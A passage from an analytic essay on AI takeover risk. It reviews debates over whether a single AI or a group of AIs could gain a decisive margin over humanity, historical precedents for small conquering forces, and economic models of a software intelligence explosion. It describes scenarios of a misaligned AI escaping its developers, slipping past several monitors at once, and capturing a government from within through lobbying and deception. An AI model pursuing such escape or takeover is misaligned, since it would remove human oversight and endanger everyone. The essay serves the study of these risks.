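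Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, objected that this reasoning depends on a radical break between present AI and superintelligence. Collier thought that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one chance. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt to deflect it. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt because failure kills everyone.

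Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, then put the objection more strongly, arguing that there would be no special system that people had to align on the first try. He compared AI to genetic engineering that made each generation of humans somewhat smarter and stronger than the last. The enhanced people might eventually be able to seize the world by force, but they would more likely rise through companies and governments. Nobody could point to the moment when someone created "the superhuman". Barnett expected waves of AI to take on increasing control in the same way, with developers correcting faults in each new version. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was hostile to some users in early 2023, but later chatbots rarely behaved like that.

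In the discussion of Barak's essay, Yudkowsky replied that the gap is between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. Even if AI progresses smoothly, people still have to cross that gap, because some system or group of systems will be the first that could take over if it were misaligned.

For a single AI, the two sides make different assumptions about the first condition. Barnett is right that there need never be a critical system. If *rL* stays below *W* permanently, no AI can ever take over alone, so there is no "first system that could win". But gradual progress doesn't guarantee that *rL* will stay below *W*. In the illustration, a four-month lead goes from harmless to decisive when progress accelerates past six times its ordinary speed, without any jump. The system that crosses the threshold might differ only slightly from the one before it, and nobody might notice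 which one it was, but it would still be the first that could take over alone if it were misaligned.

Yudkowsky's reply is correct about any world in which the condition eventually fails, but it does not show that the condition will fail. Collier made a similar point in a response to Harms. She wrote that a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world can do so by definition, but that a misaligned superintelligence need not have that capability. She called takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world it faces. Biologists had told her that the engineered organisms in the book's scenario would probably take many slow experiments to develop. She thought AIs could exceed human experts over a wide range of ability without being able to defeat humanity alone.

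The argument is different for a group of AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares say their story could have featured thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the day when an attack would succeed. If they act together, the leader's margin over the others no longer matters, because the others are on its side. *W* then has to be compared with the AIs' combined margin over humanity, which could grow large however close the AIs are to one another. Barnett's gradual transfer of control doesn't prevent that margin from growing either.

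The book's scenario is closer to a sudden jump than its defenders suggest. A company runs its new AI, Sable, on a very large number of chips for sixteen hours, using a new method that lets it think in parallel. During the run, Sable works out how to escape its developers' control. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) that engineers would probably increase the amount of parallel thinking gradually, for practical reasons. But he doubted that this would save people if the company were as careless as he expected. Barak thought it implausible that a safety method would work one day and fail completely after one such run.

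Shlegeris had a more general criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares might be right that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built in a world like today's. But by the time anyone builds it, people may have used quite powerful AI for years and seen it misbehave many times. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to show that these differences don't matter, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book about them. In the terms used here, they would have to show that *W* doesn't rise enough, or that *H* is too long for people to use what they learn. Shlegeris still thought survival was uncertain even with the extra time, and that the available defences depended on every company with dangerous models applying them competently.

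More time also helps only if the lessons remain valid. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary case in which two dozen things change between Before and After. Twelve show up early enough for people to notice, and researchers anticipate another six. The last six surprise them, a third of their safety methods fail, and everyone dies.

That conclusion depends on how many of the methods have to work. Suppose there are three, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working after the changes. If all three have to work, the chance of success is 8 in 27, or about 30 per cent. If one is enough, as when several monitors watch an AI and any of them can shut it down, the chance is 26 in 27, or about 96 per cent. Assuming independence is optimistic here, because an AI that understood the monitors would look for a way past all of them at once.

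## Historical evidence on technological jumps and small leads

The examples in the previous section used an invented figure for *W*, the margin an AI would need to defeat everyone else, and assumed the size of any jump. Researchers have looked to history for firmer evidence of how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends and how small an advantage has been enough for conquest.

### Jumps in past technologies

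The most systematic survey is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. AI Impacts collected inventions that might have caused a jump, drawing on its researchers' knowledge, online searches and public suggestions. For each invention, it looked for measurable trends, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day. It found 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

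AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new version reaches 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if, in the researchers' judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

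*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused large, robust jumps, from the Pyramid of Djoser to a superconductor discovered in 1987. Of its 38 trends, 12 contained at least one such jump. Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate.

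Other record-breakers were much less useful in practice. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. AI Impacts counted 39 large jumps, robust or not. Of these, 32 were in features such as a ship's size, which are useful but are not the product's main purpose, and none were in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. This is somewhat reassuring about AI's general ability, but less so about narrow skills such as breaking into computers, and an attacker may need only a few of those.

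Some jumps came from thresholds like the ones Yudkowsky described. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks that people watching trends in rocketry could have predicted a similar jump, the arrival of intercontinental missiles in 1957.

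AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its rates are probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. It estimated that about 4 of these would count as large and robust, but said even 4 might be too many.

It is also unclear how to turn such counts into odds for AI, because the rate per year and the rate per data point give very different results. AI Impacts' trends each averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would give a single trend about a 1 per cent chance of one in a decade. But such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points, and at that rate a series of fifty record-setting AI models would have about an even chance of including one.

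A bigger problem is that AI Impacts looked for much larger jumps than the ones that matter to the crowded-world argument. If *W* were 24 months, as in the earlier illustration, a three-year jump would let one AI win, but AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years. Even in computer chess, one of the smoothest trends in the survey, one point in 2008 was four years ahead. The survey makes a leap of a century look unlikely but gives little indication of how common three-year leaps are.

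Jumps also tended to come with faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer that jumps ahead may also be the first to enter a period of faster progress.

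### Doublings of world output

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the general form of Christiano's test to the past by checking whether world output has ever doubled in *n* years without first doubling over some period of 4*n* years or less.

The research found two exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though no earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less. Records for that period are sparse, but at the growth rate just before it, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The three centuries after 1300 were nearly a third exception, partly because output had fallen over the previous two centuries.

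The Industrial Revolution passed the test, so the only precedents for a takeoff that failed it come from prehistory or soon after. World output also doesn't measure how evenly growth was spread, which matters more for a takeover.

### Rivals in the Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised first, and its lead did not last. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, gives these shares of world industrial production, in per cent:

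| | 1750 | 1830 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 9.5 | 22.9 | 13.6 |
| Rest of Western Europe | 15.2 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 33.9 |
| United States | 0.1 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 32.0 |
| China | 32.8 | 29.8 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| India | 24.5 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Kokotajlo recalled in 2019 that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. *What made Britannia great?* argues that most of the new technology helped Britain's competitors as much as Britain, and attributes the country's growing power mainly to its unusually fast population growth. Lancashire, however, kept its lead in cotton after the technology spread. It had about 46 per cent of the world's cotton spindles in 1850 and the same share in 1903, when the technology was known everywhere. Crafts credits the county's dense network of suppliers,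 skilled workers and marketing expertise.

Supporters of the crowded-world argument can point to the first three rows of the table, where nobody gained a lasting lead. The last two rows are less comforting. China and India's combined share of world industrial production fell from 57 per cent to 5 per cent. Kokotajlo argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. The great powers kept one another in check while dividing up much of the rest of the world. If several near-equal AIs held a similar balance, humans might be in the position of the countries that were divided.

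The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws a parallel between AI and the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled ahead of the others, and describes policies meant to secure American dominance in AI. But the industrial powers had other advantages besides technology. Crafts points out that north-western Europe had pulled ahead of Asia well before the late eighteenth century. In 1750, British income per person was already more than twice China's.

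Kokotajlo also used this period to guess how large a lead would be decisive, which is the closest we have to a historical estimate of *W*. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, would very likely have defeated the whole world of 1910. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years.

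This estimate is probably too low for a contest between real rivals. The world of 1910 would have faced weapons it had never seen, whereas a country 30 years behind its rival has had decades to watch, copy and find allies. Whether an AI developer could hoard enough ideas to get that far ahead is a separate question.

### Conquest with modest advantages

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that a small force can sometimes win with much less than an overwhelming advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had defeated the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around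 the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder.

Kokotajlo thought that technology explained only part of the conquerors' success. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the men gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He suggested that the conquerors' other advantage was experience. They had learned from earlier conquests how to plan, bargain and deceive, and their opponents misjudged them.

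The American cases are a poor guide to contests between near-equals. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel weapons, horses or guns of their own, so they were far behind the Spanish in years of progress, even if each weapon had its limits. The Portuguese had a much smaller advantage, mainly in ships, armour and cannons, but they wanted only to hold ports, not to conquer whole empires.

The most common objection is that disease made these conquests possible. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew the concession after reading three history books. Afonso succeeded without the help of plague or civil war, which shows that disease isn't always necessary, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without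 it. Even if the conclusion holds only in chaotic times, the world might be chaotic enough during an AI takeoff.

Local allies may matter more for AI. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, therefore describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. One commenter added that many local peoples were hostile to one another and were looking for allies against their strongest neighbours. In this account, Cortés's success is less remarkable because he was one party to a war that others had their own reasons to fight.

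However, the Cortés case makes a crowded world look less safe, because his many rivals, including near-equals, gave him people to recruit. He faced one force as well armed as his own, an army twice the size that the Spanish governor sent to arrest him. He defeated it and enlisted the survivors. This counts against the fifth premise of the crowded-world argument, that enough of the others will not join the attacker.

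The conquerors may also have been lucky, since Cortés's men were nearly destroyed several times. Kokotajlo replied that three such successes from one small region within about 30 years could not be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third case before he found Afonso. But looking for another success does not reveal how many attempts failed. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas until they starved, and that earlier attempts to conquer India had probably failed. Without a proper count of attempts, the cases show that such conquests are possible but not how likely they are.

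### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but as Kokotajlo noted, it needed four more years to make its own bomb. This lead did not give the United States control of the world. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

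The United States did not use its early lead in nuclear weapons to take over the world, and there are two possible explanations. Even a 7,000-year jump in one technology may not have been decisive. The bombs were so expensive that the military advantage was much smaller than the jump suggests. Alternatively, the United States could have dominated the world and chose not to. Only the first explanation supports the crowded-world argument, because a hostile AI might not show the same restraint.

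The four-year delay may not carry over to AI either. Soviet scientists had a stolen design but still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A spy who copies an AI model's trained parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

### Capture from within

Wars between states are only one way of gaining power. In Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doesn't expect this of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo answered that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using better technology to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some "skullduggery". The company would already be controlled by AIs it had built or bought.

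Pizarro did something similar when he ruled through a captive emperor. The British East India Company is a closer parallel. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the commander of the Bengal ruler's army defected to the company, which later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

A balance of power among states does little to prevent an AI from capturing a government from within. The AI would acquire that government's army, computing power and alliances, and other countries may not notice or may treat the change as an internal matter. At first the AI has to overcome only the checks inside one institution, so the margin it needs may be far smaller than *W*.

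Capture could also upset the balance between countries. Forethought found that the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest is that others copy its technology. The United States could try to prevent this, but its companies would compete to sell that technology abroad. A small group that seized power and used obedient AIs to run the government could stop those sales.

Kokotajlo does not count how often attempts at capture fail, and a captured country would still face the others. But if capture is the more likely route, near-equal AIs in rival countries are poorly placed to stop it. Defenders would need AIs inside the institutions to check accounts, orders and other AIs.

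### Whether human history transfers to AI

In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argued that people can draw any conclusion from history by choosing the right technology. Another called the idea that history has no lessons at all for AI a "pretty wild claim". Cherry-picking is a more serious concern for Kokotajlo's three examples of conquest than for the survey by AI Impacts, which followed a fixed procedure and also reported the trends in which it found no jumps.

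Human history may also make leads look more fragile than they would be in AI. People carried Britain's secrets abroad, but a commenter on Forethought's essay expected leaks and spying to decline steeply once AIs do the research, because no human would hold the important knowledge. Outsiders might still break into the leader's computers, though the commenter expected the leader's AI to make that harder.

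The Spanish conquests may overstate an AI's chances of taking over, because the Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans, whereas people facing a dangerous AI would probably have years of experience with weaker ones. Kokotajlo acknowledged that no AI would have practice at taking over the world, but suggested that superior intelligence could make up for this. The Incas did learn from experience. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but the Spaniards already held the capital and he could not retake it.

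## Economic models of whether software progress can outrun computing power

In all these historical cases, people did the inventing, and better technology did not quickly produce more inventors. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement in AI will also enlarge or improve the workforce that makes the next one. Economists and AI forecasters have modeled whether this feedback loop would speed up or die down if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer affects how far a lead of a few months could widen.

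### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the feedback loop with a simple example. One AI does all the research and writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. But ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

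Now suppose the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5. These doublings take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, each three-quarters as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so in this model software would become infinitely efficient by then. Physical limits would slow progress before that point, but nobody knows when.

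The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last. Researchers express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. (This is not the *r* in the condition *rL* < *W*, which stood for the leader's rate of progress.) In the first example *r* is about 0.6, and in the second about 1.7. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes

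2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1 the doubling time never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 1, growth is faster than exponential, the second of the three kinds that Buterin described. Below 1, it gradually fades.

If software efficiency takes a month to double the first time and *r* is 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even at that slower pace, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, so a feedback loop can produce very fast progress for a while even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

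### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so Eth and Davidson drew on data about human researchers. The best data came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its central estimate was that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields included 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

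These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better ways of fine-tuning a trained model. Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4 once those were included. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of chips stops growing, so progress could either fade or accelerate within their final range.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. To show what such figures imply, Chan and colleagues used a standard model from the economics of innovation:

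d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The parameter λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* equals λ/β. Once AIs do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. If software quality initially doubles in 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

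This calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, and it depends on a surprisingly high λ. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, although researchers working in parallel often duplicate work. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speedup would take about three years.

Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true *r* could be lower or higher. Compute grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so the estimates may include gains that came from having more chips rather than from research. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, when even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

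### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would follow full automation. They imagined that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

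| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of adding parallel labour (0 = none, 1 = fully proportional) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model holds compute constant and assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. It also assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and has supplied half of all AI progress, with compute supplying the rest. As software nears its limits, *r* falls steadily to zero.

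In about 60 per cent of the runs, three or more years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 per cent, ten or more years did. In about 40 per cent, three or more years of progress took place within four months. These are years of overall progress at the recent pace, so with compute frozen, software has to make two years' worth of its usual gains for each one. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

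In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds very little. When the benefit of parallel labour is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. After the initial jump to eight times the recent pace, software doubles every 11 days, so the 24 doublings that make up three years of overall progress take nine months even without further acceleration. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires a larger initial jump or a feedback loop that keeps accelerating for longer.

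The size of that jump is partly guesswork. Five AI researchers who answered a survey thought that this much extra labour would speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times. The model's equation gives about 15 times for software, far less than 900, because extra workers get in one another's way and still have to share the same chips.

The median *r* also depends on several judgements. Davidson and Houlden started with the 1.4 from computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because efficient training produces more capable AIs as well as cheaper ones, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will probably be harder to find by 2030.

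The cut from 4 to 3 looks small for a model in which compute provides half of research effort. If compute had grown only as fast as labour in the past, half of the measured return would be due to compute. Cutting 4 to 2 and then making the same later adjustments gives an *r* of about 0.8, and progress fades. Davidson and Houlden made a smaller cut because they think the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The growth in compute hasn't increased the number of these experiments, because the training runs have grown too.

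The model's most speculative assumption is how far AI software can improve before it reaches its limits. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations, and the model assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10²⁸. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden then guess how far the brain is from the best possible learner, which would have better data and would not be limited by the size of a skull.

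Training time is another possible obstacle, since a large training run can take three months or more. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a stronger system. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation, the results hardly changed.

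### The compute objection

Sceptics reply that researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes chips. A million AI researchers might design excellent experiments, but they would still have to wait for chips to run them. Once they were using every chip as well as possible, progress would slow, because each new discovery would require more experiments than the last.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, states this objection with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

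*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, each equal to 1 at today's level. Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, at 0.5. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well compute and labour can replace each other.

If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like bakers and ovens. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker may help a little, but the hundredth adds nothing. As *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, and with *K* fixed at 1, *Y* approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is 2⁵, or 32. Software progress could then never exceed about 30 times its current pace, even with unlimited numbers of smarter AI researchers.

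| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times today's labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 5× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | no limit |

Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling in a blog post that Davidson quotes. Epoch knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where labour and equipment are often complements. One study put the elasticity of substitution between them in American manufacturing at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that, at that value, a software-only speedup would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

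The sources of many past software gains give the objection some support. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales of compute. Better training data may account for much of the rest. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find far fewer gains. Epoch also thinks some earlier analyses underestimated the pace of software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

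The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for both sides. Its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so better algorithms can evidently make up for a shortage of chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

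Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and link progress directly to compute. They measured the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. Both task length and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in their model task length must grow in proportion to compute. However, the model assumes that a software-only explosion cannot happen, so it shows only that past trends are consistent with compute driving progress.

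Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, scarce compute weakens the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, labour's share of the cost also measures its share of the contribution. An estimate of *r* that reflects growth in both labour and compute must then be divided by three when only labour grows. This lowers the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, so the loop fades.

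### Davidson's reply

Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually derive them from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment roughly doubles, but applying the formula to AI research means extrapolating to increases of a thousandfold or a millionfold. The estimates also describe the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one would progress about six times as fast as a company whose researchers were all average.

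Long-run estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones suggested that this is because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory may need decades to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

Davidson's most important point is that compute is only a means of running the experiments researchers need. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs show what will work in the best systems, and that these experiments grow as fast as the systems do. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer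 such experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down.

This is a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments alone determine the pace of progress, but it is weaker against Epoch's point about scale. Researchers may have needed few giant experiments because they got new ideas to try with each generation of hardware, an advantage they would lose if the stock of chips were fixed.

Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. A ρ of −0.4 implies that an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold. Such researchers could eliminate bugs, stop failing experiments early and learn more from small models. Talking to AI researchers about these possibilities convinced him that a limit below tenfold was implausible. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. That would leave the early part of a speedup mostly intact, though the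 table shows that once labour has grown a thousandfold, progress is three times as fast with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2.

Despite the bottlenecks, Davidson put the chance of a very large software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, meaning a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that increase would take five years.

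### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per worker when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, labour and compute are good substitutes.

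They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means labour and compute are substitutes, and a value below 1 means they are complements. The first version of their model used raw compute and gave 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. The second used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, and gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

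The two versions conflict because, relative to researchers' wages, compute became far cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute as its price fell, as they would if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of each frontier experiment rose, and companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

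The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which is a serious weakness in the version that depends on that number.

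If σ is above 1, a software explosion again depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps effective research effort, and progress can accelerate without limit only if discoveries become easier as software improves. But if discoveries did become easier, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

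### Partial automation

An AI that does most research tasks may still have to wait for people to do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which provide more AI labour per chip, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. In its model all the tasks are necessary, so running more copies of the same AI does little to make up for a shortage of people.

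Cunningham and colleagues ask whether partial automation could already sustain an acceleration with no growth in human labour or compute. In their model, the product of three numbers must exceed 1 for this to happen. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much algorithmic progress raises AI capability, which they put at 6.5 on a scale built from Epoch's index of AI models. The third is how much a rise in capability adds to research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5).

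Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and it has been rising. The product is therefore about 0.6, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. This does not conflict with the higher estimates of *r*, which apply to a world where AIs already do all the research.

Crossing the threshold might cause only a spurt of progress. Suppose an AI company splits its computing costs equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the company's efficiency would only double. AIs might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms and other work that computers can check, but not at tasks that depend on slow feedback from the physical world. The leader could then get far ahead in AI research without getting as far ahead in the skills needed for a takeover.

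### What experiments could settle

More historical data of the same kind would not separate the contributions of compute and labour, because both grew together. An experiment could vary one while holding the other fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

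METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a smaller test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and that AI agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets below a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000. Such tests can measure the returns to research on small models, but only companies with enormous numbers of chips can check whether the results hold for frontier models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must.

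### What each answer means for a lead

Suppose two developers fully automate their research 30 days apart, and each needs 30 days for its first doubling of software. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as good. If *r* is 0.7, the leader reaches a 32-fold improvement after about 296 days, when the follower has reached 26-fold. The leader's advantage has shrunk from a factor of 2 to about 1.2. If *r* is 3, the leader reaches 32-fold after 73 days, when the follower is just past threefold. The leader is still 30 days ahead, but its advantage has grown to a factor of 10.

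If compute limits progress, a rival with as many chips as the leader can keep pace. The crowded-world argument is stronger in this case, provided that no developer controls most of the chips. Chips also take years to manufacture and install, so other companies and governments have time to notice if one developer is pulling ahead.

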